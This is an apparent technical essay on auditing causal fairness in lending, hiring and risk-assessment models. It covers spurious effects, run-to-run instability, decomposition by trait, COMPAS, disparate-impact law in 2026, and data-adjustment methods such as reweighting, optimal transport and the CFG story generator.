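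The auditor measures this kind of variation by estimating S separately in each branch and testing whether the estimates differ by more than their standard errors allow. With 1,000 applicants per branch, the standard error of the difference is about 0.016, so 0.24 is far beyond chance. (Splitting people by age instead would remove the effect under study.)

Whether this is unfair depends on who competes with whom. If each branch has its own loan budget, younger applicants in both branches lose out to older ones, even with an overall S of zero. Most of these younger applicants belong to x0 in the north and x1 in the south.

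Small segments make this harder. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses a standard large-sample test for groups above a minimum size of 30 people and a Bayesian test for smaller ones. A subgroup of 10 needs at least 6 rejections before the test finds it disadvantaged if 30% of all applicants are rejected, and at least 8 if 40% are. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recommends the same pair of tests instead of a single fixed threshold for every group. Both test for total gaps. Estimating S in a small segment is harder still, because some ages may be missing from one of the groups.

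An auditor who tests many segments will also find some effects by chance. With 40 branches and no real effects, two would fail a 5% test on average. Tang and colleagues combine their certification test with a standard correction that limits the expected share of accusations that are false. Huang and Hooker search for differences between segments only after a model has failed the overall test. That saves work, but it would miss the effects in the lender's two branches because the overall effect is zero.

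### Models that change when retrained

Many training procedures involve chance, such as a random order of the records. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reports that a standard measure of accuracy stays fairly stable from run to run while fairness scores vary widely. They even vary between passes through the data within one run, after accuracy has settled.

More test data doesn't reduce this variation, as Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) show for speech recognition in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They trained the same system six times with different random seeds. The error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 percentage points between runs, while the usual 95% interval from one run was only 1.76 points wide. On another dataset, they increased the number of test recordings from 2,333 to 8,998. This made the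 sampling interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22.

Ordinary validation wouldn't have revealed the problem. On held-out recordings similar to the training data, the six runs' overall error rates were within 0.04 points of each other. Training on more varied data reduced the differences between seeds but didn't eliminate them.

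Some systems hardly vary at all. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) used 20 different seeds to rerun a bias-mitigation method for an early-warning system, and the results for gender and residency were identical. The method chose which group to help based on group size, so the seed couldn't change the direction of the correction. An auditor therefore has to measure instability in each system.

None of these studies measured S, but its formula shows how retraining could affect it. Retraining can change how the model scores people of each age, but not the ages of the people in the audit. If the lender's weight on age ranged from 0.25 to 0.35 across runs, S would range from 0.10 to 0.14. If both groups had the same mix of ages, S would be zero in every run, however much the weight varied.

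To measure the instability, an engineer retrains the model several times and computes S for the same people each time. If σ_s is the sampling error, σ_r the standard deviation between runs and R the number of runs, the average S over the runs has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{R}}$$

More runs reduce only the second term. If σ_s is 0.056, as it seems to be in the FairCauseSyn table, a hundred training runs on the same patients would still leave an error of at least 0.056.

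A lender that uses one fixed model needs to know that model's S, and σ_r doesn't matter until the next retraining, unless the lender trained 20 models and showed the auditor only the best one. The value of σ_r also matters to someone who claims that a repair method works in general.

Comparing models in pairs removes some of the noise. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, tested causal repairs in 2,640 training runs and found that the noise from seeds was about as large as the effects they wanted to measure, so they compared each repaired run with an unrepaired run that had the same seed and settings. An auditor can similarly compute S before and after a repair on each bootstrap sample of people and take the difference. The two estimates share much of their sampling error, so the interval for the change can be much narrower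 than the interval for either S.

Individual results may vary from run to run even when group averages are stable. In the lender's repair, a coin toss decides whether each member of x1 without a stable job counts as having one. With 500 members of x1, the tosses change the group's average score by only about 0.007 from run to run. But each toss changes that person's score by 0.4, which is often enough to decide whether they get the loan. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) uses a measure called self-consistency to find decisions that vary this much between trained models, and proposes combining several models and making no automatic decision where the result would be arbitrary. An earlier version of the work, *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), concludes that the problem is so common that it is arguably unreasonable to put much faith in fairness metrics in practice. That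 seems too strong for an audit of S, which is about group averages, but a small S doesn't mean that individual applicants get consistent treatment.

A fixed model can also give slightly different scores on different hardware or at lower numerical precision. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, ran the same models with different kinds of arithmetic and compared the audit verdicts. For a small language model and two simpler types of model, settings that companies commonly use to save computing power changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose sampling interval contained the pass mark, and none of the other 43. Under Huang and Hooker's rule, an interval that contains the pass mark means "insufficient information", so an auditor following it would not have issued a pass or a fail in cases like those six.

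## Deciding which confounders a model may use

Suppose an auditor has enough data to know that S is large enough to matter. S is a single number, but a court or a lender's managers usually decide which particular traits a model may use. They may accept age and reject the region where someone grew up. To apply that decision, the auditor has to know how much of S comes from each trait.

### Splitting the spurious effect by trait

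Learning that someone belongs to group x1 tells us something about their background. In the lender's data, for example, people in x1 are more likely to be over 40. In *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) split the spurious effect by choosing which parts of a person's background to update on this information.

Abduction is the first step of a counterfactual calculation, in which the analyst infers all of a person's background factors from what is known about that person. In partial abduction, the analyst uses the knowledge that X = x to update only some of the factors and leaves the rest at their distribution in the whole population. If the analyst updates all of them, the mean outcome is E(Y | x), the ordinary mean of the group. If the analyst updates none, the mean is E(Y_x), the mean outcome if everyone's X were set to x. The difference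 between these two means is the experimental spurious effect of group x.

To split it, start with every factor responding, then hold them one trait at a time. Number the traits from 1 to k and write M_i for the mean outcome when the analyst holds the factors behind the first i traits. Then M_0 is E(Y | x), M_k is E(Y_x), and

$$E(Y \mid x) - E(Y_x) = (M_0 - M_1) + (M_1 - M_2) + \dots + (M_{k-1} - M_k)$$

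Each bracket is the contribution of one trait. The sum telescopes, meaning that the middle terms cancel, so the contributions always add up to the total. If there are no hidden common causes, ordinary records are enough to compute every term:

$$M_i = \sum_z E(Y \mid x, z)\; P(z_{i+1}, \dots, z_k \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_i)\; P(z_1, \dots, z_i)$$

The first i traits are as common here as in the whole population. The remaining traits are as common as they are among members of group x with the same first i traits.

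Take the second lender, whose score is 0.4 + 0.2 for being over 40 + 0.2 for growing up in the home region, and whose two spurious effects cancel. Assume equally large groups, so that 50% of all applicants are over 40 and 40% are from the region. For x1, the steps are:

| Traits held at population shares | Share over 40 | Share from the region | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
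| Age | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| Age and region | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.58 |

Age contributes 0.58 − 0.54 = +0.04 and region contributes 0.54 − 0.58 = −0.04. Each is half the corresponding difference between the two groups (+0.08 and −0.08), because this measure compares x1 with the whole population, and half of the population is x1. Dividing each contribution for x1 by P(x0), here 0.5, gives the corresponding part of S.

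### Causal order and hidden common causes

The formula works only if the analyst takes the traits in causal order, with causes before effects. Suppose age influences where people grew up, perhaps because families left the region over the decades. Fixing the factors behind age also fixes age, but region still depends on age even after we fix the other factors behind it. The records show how often older and younger people come from the region, but not which individuals would have grown up elsewhere if they had been born later.

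Plečko and Bareinboim prove the point with two models that produce the same records. In both, one trait influences a second, but by different rules. If an analyst holds only the factors behind the second trait, the mean outcome for x0 is 1 in one model and 0.93 in the other. The analyst could not determine which mean is right, however many records were collected.

If neither trait influences the other, either can come first. The two orders may give different splits when the score depends on a combination of traits, so an analyst should report both splits.

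A hidden common cause, such as family wealth, might influence group membership, home region and schooling. Its share of the gap then belongs to no single trait, so the paper assigns contributions to the hidden factors instead. It considers factors that have one causal path to X and another to Y that doesn't pass through X. According to the paper, the records are enough to compute the contribution of a set of such factors if none of them influences Y directly and the set includes every such factor that influences the traits in question.

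These conditions seem too weak. In one of the paper's examples, everyone in x1 has at least one of two hidden factors, and each factor also influences a different trait. The spurious effect is 1/6. Working from the model's equations, the paper attributes 1/24 to the first factor and 1/8 to the second. The formulas that *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* gives for this diagram attribute 1/12 to each, because they don't account for the fact that a member of x1 who lacks the first factor must have the second. Both splits add up to the correct total, but an analyst who suspects several hidden causes of X should treat the split as approximate.

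Even without hidden causes, the method needs a causal diagram of the individual confounders. The standard fairness model avoids this by treating all confounders as a single group. Plečko and Bareinboim call the need for a full diagram the main limitation of their approach and suggest grouping related traits to make the diagram smaller.

### Age and sex in the COMPAS data

The paper applies the method to COMPAS, with white defendants as x0 and non-white defendants as x1. The experimental spurious effect for white defendants is −0.026 ± 0.004, which means COMPAS labels them high-risk 2.6 percentage points less often than it would label all defendants if everyone's race were set to white. Sex contributes −0.004 ± 0.002 and age −0.022 ± 0.004, so age accounts for about 85% of the effect.

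This compares white defendants with the outcome under an intervention on all defendants, including white ones, so it is not the gap between white and non-white defendants. Dividing by the share of defendants who are not white and reversing the sign gives that gap. If the share is two thirds, the gap is about 3.9 points, with 3.3 from age and 0.6 from sex. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim estimate the group-to-group effect directly and get 3.75 ± 1.58 points, which is consistent with this.

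Nobody knows what links race with age and sex among defendants in Broward County, so the caution about hidden causes applies here too. But the numbers also have a simpler interpretation that doesn't depend on the diagram. Adjusting the white defendants to have the same mix of men and women as all defendants raises their high-risk rate by 0.4 points. Matching the mix of ages as well raises it by another 2.2 points.

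### The case for allowing a trait

Under the US legal doctrine of business necessity, a decision-maker may use a trait that produces a group gap if the task justifies it. Suppose a court rules that COMPAS may use age, but not sex, to predict reoffending. The 3.3 points from age are then acceptable, and only the 0.6 points from sex count against the tool. An auditor who had only the total for all the confounders couldn't apply the ruling. The basic form of the Fairness Cookbook by Plečko and Bareinboim has the same limitation, because it lets the analyst accept or reject the confounders only as a whole.

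The simplest argument for allowing age is that it is relevant to reoffending. Xiong and Gao (2026), in *Technical Report*, estimate that age explains about 13% of the variation in reoffending in the COMPAS data, compared with 5% for race and 3% for sex. In a regression without criminal history, they find that among black men, the odds of reoffending are about 60% higher for those under 25 than for those aged 25 to 45, and about 35% lower for those over 45.

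Sex is a less consistent predictor. Among black defendants aged 25 to 45, women's odds of reoffending are about 46% lower than men's, but among white defendants of the same age the difference almost disappears. A tool that lowered every woman's score by the same amount would therefore be wrong for many of them. (Xiong and Gao's model can't tell us about S, because it treats race, sex and age as unconnected root causes. Race then has no spurious effect by assumption.)

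The other argument for allowing age is that group membership didn't cause it. Two people of the same age get the same treatment whichever group they belong to, and nobody's score would change if they had belonged to the other group. Removing the influence of age would also affect people within each group. For the first lender, older members of x0 would lose an advantage that may reflect a real difference in repayment, even though x0 isn't the group that benefits on average.

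Relevance can't be the only test, however. *Fair Enough?* describes surveys by Albach and Wright (2021) in which 2,157 people judged whether it was fair to use various traits. Their answers depended mostly on whether they thought a trait was relevant or made predictions more accurate. But if every trait that improves accuracy counts as a business necessity, hardly anything counts as indirect discrimination.

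Allowing a lender to use age despite a racial gap also doesn't settle whether it may treat people differently because of their age. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by age, as well as by race and sex. The lender therefore has to justify using age despite both the gap between x0 and x1 and the gap between old and young.

### Redlining and associations with a history

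Redlining is denying loans or services to people in certain neighbourhoods, typically ones where most residents belong to a racial minority. A lender can do this without recording anyone's race, because the postcode acts as a proxy for it.

In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim list postcode as an example of a confounder. This makes sense if we imagine changing an applicant's race on the day they apply, since their address would stay the same. But suppose a lender subtracts 0.2 from the score of everyone in one district, where 50% of x1 and 10% of x0 live. Members of x1 lose 0.08 more on average than members of x0, and this difference is entirely spurious. D and I are both zero, so the lender's model is counterfactually fair. A causal adjustment that removes only the effects of X would leave the redlining in place.

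A milder case is Amazon's same-day delivery, which Bloomberg investigated in 2016 and *Fair Enough?* uses as an example of confounding. In Boston, Amazon served the areas surrounding Roxbury but not Roxbury itself, where 59% of residents were black. Amazon said neighbourhood demographics had played no part in its choices, and it later extended the service to the whole metropolitan area. The statement may well be true, but it concerns only a direct effect of race and leaves open whether the criteria Amazon did use were good reasons to leave Roxbury out.

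Age, like postcode, is often a stand-in for something else, so that alone can't explain why age might be acceptable and postcode not. A lender may care about age only because older applicants tend to have steadier incomes. In either case, the lender can measure what it cares about, such as income or existing debt, and check whether the stand-in still improves its predictions. If it doesn't, the lender can't claim that using it is necessary. If it does, the lender should find out why before relying on it.

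How the association arose also matters. Suppose that few members of x1 grew up in the second lender's home region because landlords there once refused to rent to their parents. In the diagram, X doesn't cause where anyone grew up, but the 0.08 that x1 loses through the association still results from discrimination. The numbers would be the same if the families had preferred to live elsewhere. Plečko and Bareinboim draw a similar distinction between women who leave accounting by choice and those who leave because of adverse conditions. They also note that their COMPAS diagram doesn't specify the historical and social processes that link race with age and sex. The dashed arrow shows only that an association exists, so an analyst has to look outside the dataset to learn how it arose.

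Even the age gap in COMPAS might have such a history. Race doesn't cause anyone's age, but the records contain only people the police arrested. If officers are quicker to arrest young black people than other young people, race affects which ages appear in the records. The age gap would then partly reflect policing, and the argument that "X did not cause it" would be much weaker.

Researchers judge the same kind of effect differently. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* describes the spurious effect of race on COMPAS scores as evidence of racial bias, and suggests it may explain why false positives were more common among black defendants. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a court that allows both age and sex, and find no violation in the spurious effect.

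### How much a permitted trait may count

Permission to use a trait leaves open how much weight it may have. As we saw with counterfactual fairness, a lender could double the weight on age, and with it the spurious gap, and still meet the definition. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* proposes a rule that closes this loophole:

- If an effect is not a business necessity, it must be zero in the predictions.
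- If it is a business necessity, it must be as large in the predictions as in the real outcomes.

If older applicants repay more often, and this creates a gap of 0.12 between the groups' repayment rates, then the lender's predictions may contain a spurious gap of 0.12 but not 0.24. A gap of 0.05 would also break the rule, because the predictions would understate a difference that the lender is allowed to use.

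The rule leads towards predictive parity if every effect is a business necessity, and towards demographic parity if none is. Predictive parity requires people with the same score to have the same average outcome in both groups. The two criteria are incompatible whenever the groups' real outcomes differ. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that choosing between them means making a series of smaller choices about which routes to allow.

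In their COMPAS example, the spurious effect was 3.17 ± 1.53 points for actual reoffending and 3.75 ± 1.58 points for the tool's predictions. The difference was not significant (p = 0.30), so they concluded that the spurious effect passed. This is weak evidence by the standard of an equivalence test, because with intervals this wide the tool could exaggerate the effect by a point or more without failing.

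The rule also assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate. Records of reoffending contain only the offences that the authorities learned of. If police watch one group more closely, the recorded gap will be larger than the real one, and the rule will require the predictions to reproduce the error.

Plečko and Bareinboim note that the rule extends to more detailed sets of routes, so a court could apply it to one trait at a time. Under the ruling that allows age but not sex, the part of the spurious effect due to age would have to match its counterpart in real reoffending, and the part due to sex would have to be zero. (How to build a model that meets such requirements is a separate problem.)

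### Can race or sex be a cause?

All of this assumes that we can separate a person's group from their background and ask how one relates to the other. Some scholars doubt this. *Fair Enough?* summarises an argument by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), who distinguish the causes of a thing from the features that make it what it is. For example, believing in the resurrection of Christ is part of what being a Catholic means, so neither causes the other and there is no arrow to draw between them in a causal diagram.

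If race and sex are social categories of this kind, some traits that an analyst puts in Z or W may be part of X. Living in certain neighbourhoods or doing certain kinds of work might be part of what it is to belong to a race or sex in a particular society. It would then make little sense to ask how a person would have fared with a different race but the same neighbourhood, and the split into D, I and S would have no clear meaning.

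The line between indirect and spurious effects is hard to draw even if race is a cause, because it depends on when we imagine race changing. Address is a confounder if we imagine the change on the day someone applies. But if an applicant's race had been different from birth, landlords and schools might have treated them differently, and they might now live somewhere else, which would make address a mediator. The choice matters in practice because a program such as fairadapt alters mediators and leaves confounders unchanged.

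One reply, proposed by Greiner and Rubin (2011), is to study the perception of a person's group instead of the group itself. A researcher can't change an applicant's race but can change the name on a CV and see whether employers respond differently. This approach gives the direct effect a clear meaning and suits cases where a person or a model reacts to a signal at a known moment.

However, it doesn't preserve the distinction between indirect and spurious effects. Changing the name on a CV doesn't change the applicant's education or work history, so every other trait becomes a confounder. I is then zero by definition, and S includes whatever was previously in I. For the first lender, S would become −0.12 + 0.12 = 0, and the disadvantage that x1 suffers through unstable jobs would no longer appear in the decomposition. *Fair Enough?* adds that researchers still need to understand what a name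 or a declared origin signals to people, which again raises the question of what the category means.

Another reply is that a causal claim describes the process that generates an outcome, and a cause need not be something anyone could manipulate. *Fair Enough?* associates this view with the sociologist John Goldthorpe. On this view, a researcher can investigate how landlords' treatment of black tenants affected where families live without imagining that anyone's race changes. Plečko and Bareinboim take a broadly similar position, that counterfactuals about race have a definite meaning once someone has specified a model. Neither reply shows that a particular diagram is right.

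I think the objection weakens the labels more than the judgements about particular traits. A court that considers postcode an unacceptable basis for lending can forbid it whether it is a confounder, a mediator or part of what race means. An auditor can report the contribution of each disputed trait under both classifications. The objection is more serious for anyone who argues that a trait must be acceptable because its effect is "only" spurious, since that argument depends entirely on the label.

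### US and EU law in late 2026

Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, an employer is liable if an employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, unless the employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The wording doesn't distinguish confounders from mediators, so a hiring model that scores people by postcode could have a disparate impact whether postcode is a confounder or a mediator.

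The federal government turned against this doctrine after an executive order in 2025. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. According to the opinion, employers need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Claimants must show that the specific practice directly caused the unequal outcomes and identify an alternative that would work equally well for the employer and produce less inequality.

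A split by trait could help with the first of these requirements, because it shows which input produces the gap. To meet the second, the claimant would need an equally accurate model that doesn't use that input.

The opinion doesn't change the statute, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that it doesn't bind courts. Private and state-law claims remain possible, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Federal enforcement has shrunk in other fields too. The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission made a similar decision (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a final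 rule by the health department.

The equivalent in the EU's equality directives is indirect discrimination. Under Directive 2006/54/EC, on equal treatment of men and women at work, an apparently neutral criterion that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". Other directives cover race and sex in access to goods and services, but the directive that covers age applies only to employment. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers process sensitive data such as race where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, an auditor could not calculate a spurious effect of race.

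An employer who can show only that a trait is useful would satisfy the Justice Department's reading of Title VII but not the EU directive, which also requires the employer to show that using the trait is necessary.

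## Removing spurious associations from the data

Suppose the repaired lender's managers decide that age should no longer produce a gap between the groups. Stable jobs are now equally common in x0 and x1, so the whole remaining gap of 0.12 is spurious. An engineer can try to remove it by changing the data, but the result depends on whether the changes apply only to the records the model learns from or also to each new applicant's details.

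### Weighting the training records

The gap exists because X and Z are associated, so the obvious step is to remove that association from the training records. The engineer can give each record the weight

$$\omega(x, z) = \frac{P(x)\,P(z)}{P(x, z)}$$

With 1,000 applicants, 500 from each group, x1 has 350 members over 40 and 150 younger ones. Each older member of x1 counts as 0.71 people and each younger one as 1.67, so both sets count as 250. In x0, the older members get the weight of 1.67 and the younger ones 0.71. In the weighted data, half of each group is over 40.

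The engineer then trains the model and gets the same formula as before. The weights change how much each record counts, but older applicants still score 0.3 more than younger ones with the same kind of job, so the coefficient on age stays at 0.3. Among the next day's applicants, who have no weights, 70% of those in x1 are over 40, against 30% in x0, so the gap is still 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

An engineer who tests the model on the weighted records won't notice. Both groups average 0.63 there, and the gap is zero.

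Weighting can even widen the spurious gap. If the training labels still contain x1's old loss through unstable jobs, a model trained without weights gives age a coefficient of 0.252. With the weights, x1 makes up half of each age group, so the loss lowers the average label equally in both, and the coefficient returns to 0.3. This corrects the estimate of age's effect but increases the spurious gap from 0.10 to 0.12.

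Discarding records has the same limitation. Plečko and Meinshausen noticed that sex is associated with age and race in the Adult census data, although their causal diagram doesn't link sex to either one. They attributed the association to biased sampling and subsampled the records to reduce it. Subsampling is reasonable for testing a method that assumes no such link, but the results can't show how the method would treat real applicants whose ages differ by sex.

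### Changing each applicant's inputs

To close the gap for real applicants, the engineer can adjust their ages before passing them to the model. With x0 as the baseline, the share of x1 counted as over 40 should fall from 70% to 30%. Each x1 applicant over 40 stays in that category with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, and otherwise counts as younger. Ages in x0 stay the same. Both groups then average 0.57, so the gap is zero.

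As with jobs, the coin toss is needed only because age has two categories. With exact ages, the engineer could match ranks instead, as fairadapt does for education and salary. If the score is numerical, the lender could also average over the possible tosses and give every older member of x1 43% of the usual 0.3 points.

The program fairadapt has the right structure for this. It adapts both the training data and the new data (Plečko, Bennett and Meinshausen, 2024). In the original method, Plečko and Meinshausen allow training on either the original records or adapted records with adapted outcomes, and suggest choosing between the two by cross-validation. In both cases, they require the prediction to use each new person's adapted data.

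By default, though, fairadapt leaves age unchanged, because it adapts only variables that the protected attribute causes. To remove the spurious effect, Okanović and colleagues add an arrow from X to Z. The program then treats age as if group membership had caused it and matches its distribution to the baseline group's. The arrow is there only to produce this adjustment and isn't a claim that sex causes age.

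### Two kinds of independence

The weights above make X independent of Z. Reweighing, an older method from Kamiran and Calders, makes X independent of the outcome Y. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) gives the weight for each combination of group and outcome as its expected frequency divided by its observed frequency. The labels don't change. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) explains that the method typically gives extra weight to successful members of an underrepresented group and unsuccessful members of an overrepresented one.

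To compare the two, suppose the repaired lender predicts repayment. In both groups, 48% of younger applicants and 78% of older ones repay, so 285 of the 500 members of x0 and 345 of the 500 members of x1 repay. If repayment were independent of group, 315 members of each group would repay. Reweighing therefore counts each member who repays as 315/285 = 1.11 people in x0 and 315/345 = 0.91 in x1. It counts each member who defaults as 0.86 people in x0 and 1.19 in x1.

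Now let a model learn a separate repayment rate for each combination of its inputs, and apply it to real, unweighted applicants:

| Training weights | Inputs | D | S | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Age | 0 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| X independent of Z | Age, with or without group | 0 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| X independent of Y | Age | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| X independent of Y | Age and group | −0.12 | +0.13 | +0.01 |

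Reweighing nearly closes the gap if the model can use group membership, but only by creating a direct effect that offsets the spurious effect, S, which is slightly larger than before. Without group membership, the model can't create this offsetting effect, and most of the gap remains.

This may partly explain why reweighing left causal effects in the COMPAS comparison described earlier. In a separate benchmark by Golob and colleagues on synthetic versions of the Adult and COMPAS data, reweighing increased the total gap in three of four settings, including one on Adult where it rose from 0.073 to 0.085. In the fourth, on COMPAS, the gap fell from 0.190 to 0.093.

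*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) studies how reweighing redistributes a model's errors between groups. It uses simulated data in which the other inputs are independent of group membership, so there is no spurious effect. It cautions that reweighing may behave differently when race is not an input and correlated traits carry the group differences, as in the third row of the table.

### Moving traits in causal order

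Most lenders use more than one trait, and traits depend on each other. If older people hold steadier jobs, adjusting age in the data should also change job stability. Plečko and Bareinboim's procedure for this, Causal Individual Fairness, uses optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with as little change as possible. For a single numerical trait, this means matching ranks.

The procedure moves one group onto the other in three steps. With x0 as the target, they are:

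1. Give each member of x1 the background Z of the equally ranked member of x0.
2. Compare their mediator W with those of x1 members who share their original background. Replace it with the equally ranked value among x0 members who have the new background.
3. Do the same for the outcome Y, given the original and the new values of Z and W.

A new applicant has no outcome yet, so the third step applies only to training records.

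The analyst can exempt Z or W as a business necessity. If the lender accepts jobs but not age as a criterion, the procedure compares each person's job only with the jobs of people in the same group, first at the person's original age and then at their new one. This removes the part of the job difference that comes from age but keeps the part that comes from group membership. Leaving the jobs unchanged would leave some of S in the data, because S includes age's influence through jobs.

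Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the direct effect on the transformed outcome is zero. The spurious effect is also zero unless Z is exempt, and the indirect effect is zero unless W is exempt.

*Fair Clustering* uses a similar procedure with a separate switch for each effect, and it also bounds the spurious effect that remains when transport is imperfect. Suppose that W is already adapted and the model doesn't use X. If the groups' distributions of Z still differ by a total of δ, summed over all backgrounds, the remaining spurious effect is at most δ times the highest average score at any background. For example, if the lender's adjustment leaves 33% of x1 over 40 instead of 30%, then δ is 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06, the highest average is 0.78, and the bound is about 0.047. The actual gap would be 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009, well below the bound.

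Plečko and Bareinboim use a hiring example to explain why not to move all the variables at once. A company tests its applicants, and half of the men and half of the women get a high mark. The company tosses a coin for each applicant and hires those who get heads. It also hires every man with a high mark and every woman with a low mark, so it hires 75% of each sex.

The company then maps the joint distribution of women's marks and hiring outcomes onto the men's. High and low marks differ only slightly, so changing a mark alters the data less than changing an outcome. The map that alters the data least gives a low mark to every woman who had a high mark but wasn't hired. It also raises the marks of half the women with low marks, all of whom were hired. The two distributions now match exactly.

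However, a woman's new mark depends on her coin flip. Women who had high marks keep them if they got heads and lose them if they got tails. If we apply the men's hiring rule to the women's new marks, the company hires 62.5% of the women instead of 75%, so an indirect effect of −12.5 points remains. The sequential procedure avoids this because it determines the marks before using the outcomes. In this example the marks already match, so the procedure wouldn't change them.

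Similarly, if the lender adjusted age and repayment jointly, an applicant's adjusted age could depend on whether they had repaid. The lender also couldn't apply that adjustment to new applicants, because it doesn't know yet whether they will repay.

One can move several inputs jointly without the outcome, and doing so requires no causal diagram. Sequential transport instead moves each trait conditional on its already moved causes, so the new combinations respect the dependencies in the diagram (*Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis*, 2026). Its one-variable maps also apply directly to new people, whereas joint transport generally requires a new calculation (*Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, 2024).

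### Real ages and adjusted ages

The guarantee of a zero spurious effect holds only for the adjusted traits, so I think it needs a qualification. An auditor who uses the applicants' real ages will find a nonzero spurious effect.

When the lender tosses a coin for older members of x1, applicants over 40 average 0.78 in x0 but only 0.61 in x1, while younger applicants average 0.48 in both. With real ages, D + I is −0.05 and S is +0.05, so the two cancel, as they did when an engineer subtracted a constant from every score in x1. Moving the ages is the same as subtracting a constant when the ages are exact, the score is linear and the age difference is the same at every rank.

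Adjusting jobs doesn't cause this problem, because X influences jobs. If a member of x1 had belonged to x0, they would have had x0's job prospects, which the adjustment gives them. But their age would have been the same, and as a member of x1 they may lose credit for it that they would have kept as a member of x0. The adjusted model therefore closes the gap but is no longer counterfactually fair, unless we take the added arrow from X to Z literally.

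The accountancy startup is a more extreme case. The women there are one unit younger than the men and score one unit higher at any given age. The sequential procedure makes each woman one unit older, then gives her the test score of the equally ranked man of her new age, which is the score she already had. The company would make the same decisions as before. When computed from real ages, those decisions contain indirect and spurious effects of 15 points each, but an audit of the adjusted data would find neither.

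If a lender wants to remove the group gap from age, it can transport ages at prediction time. If it also wants people of the same age and with the same job prospects to get the same score on average, it has to stop age from influencing the scores or find a use of age that happens to average out. In either case, auditors should state which ages they used.

### Generating text from adjusted records

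When a system generates fictional people, it can choose their ages, so there are no real ages to conflict with the adjusted ones. Okanović and colleagues use this in a system called CFG, for causally fair generation. An analyst might ask a language model for stories about job applicants, to test an employment service, without reproducing the link between sex and salary. CFG works in five steps:

1. A language model identifies the traits in the request and separates those the user has supplied from those the story needs.
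2. CFG estimates how these traits are distributed in a real population, using survey data.
3. It obtains a causal diagram from a library or asks a language model to propose one.
4. The user chooses which effects to remove and which routes to permit. CFG then uses fairadapt to adjust the population data.
5. CFG draws a person from the adjusted distribution and puts their traits into the prompt as fixed facts. A language model writes the story, and CFG checks that the traits appear in it.

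The language model that writes the story doesn't set the person's salary, whereas in FairCauseSyn a language model writes the patient records.

Okanović and colleagues tested CFG with Qwen3-4B, Llama 3-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4-31B. They used four datasets of 8,192 records each. Three came from US surveys of drug use, health and employment, and the fourth was synthetic, with known causal effects. Qwen3.8-27B also extracted the traits from all four models' finished stories, and the researchers used those traits to estimate the effects.

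After all three effects were fully removed, the 95% interval for the total gap included zero in all 20 comparisons, which covered five combinations of dataset and outcome with each of the four models. The samples are large, so wide intervals are unlikely to explain this result. With a rate near 50%, 8,192 stories split equally between two groups give an interval of about ±2 points.

The sizes of the effects are stronger evidence. These are the averages for the final outcome in each dataset, ignoring signs, in percentage points:

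| | Before removal | After full removal |
|---|---|---|
| Total gap | 6.56 | 0.54 |
| Direct | 6.82 | 0.40 |
| Indirect | 2.62 | 0.20 |
| Spurious | 2.98 | 0.07 |

All three parts are small, so the total isn't the result of large effects cancelling out. When the researchers removed only the spurious effect, it fell to 0.08 points.

The four models gave similar results, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they all received traits that CFG had already drawn. The extracted traits matched the drawn ones 98.7% to nearly 100% of the time. The experiment mainly shows that the adjustment worked on the data and that the models could write down the traits they were given.

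The researchers also used only one generation seed. Their intervals reflect the uncertainty of the estimates and leave out any variation between generation runs.

In the main experiments, CFG also generated the ages. Okanović and colleagues note that supplying the original background traits would keep their association with X, so when they tested requests that included background traits as well as sex or race, they supplied adjusted traits. A service that received real people's ages would have to overwrite them or accept the spurious gap.

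CFG also keeps or removes all the background traits together, so it could not implement a court ruling that allows age but not sex as a basis for predicting reoffending. The researchers list selective adjustment as future work.

The diagram also has to give each trait the right role. In a test with 12 reference diagrams, each presented with its variables in five different orders, the best language model reproduced the whole diagram 85% of the time. In a case about moderating online posts, with the author's language as X, the model classified a post's content as a background trait in three of the five presentations, while the reference treated it as something language influences. Both readings are defensible, but the choice between them changes which effect the gap is attributed to.

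### Cutting paths in synthetic tables

A hospital or statistics agency may publish a synthetic table in place of real records and let others train models on it. DECAF, a generator from 2021, lets the publisher remove unfair routes from such a table. It has a small neural network for each column, whose only inputs are that column's direct causes. To cut the arrow from a cause to a column, DECAF gives that column's network a value drawn at random from the cause's overall distribution instead of the value in the same row.

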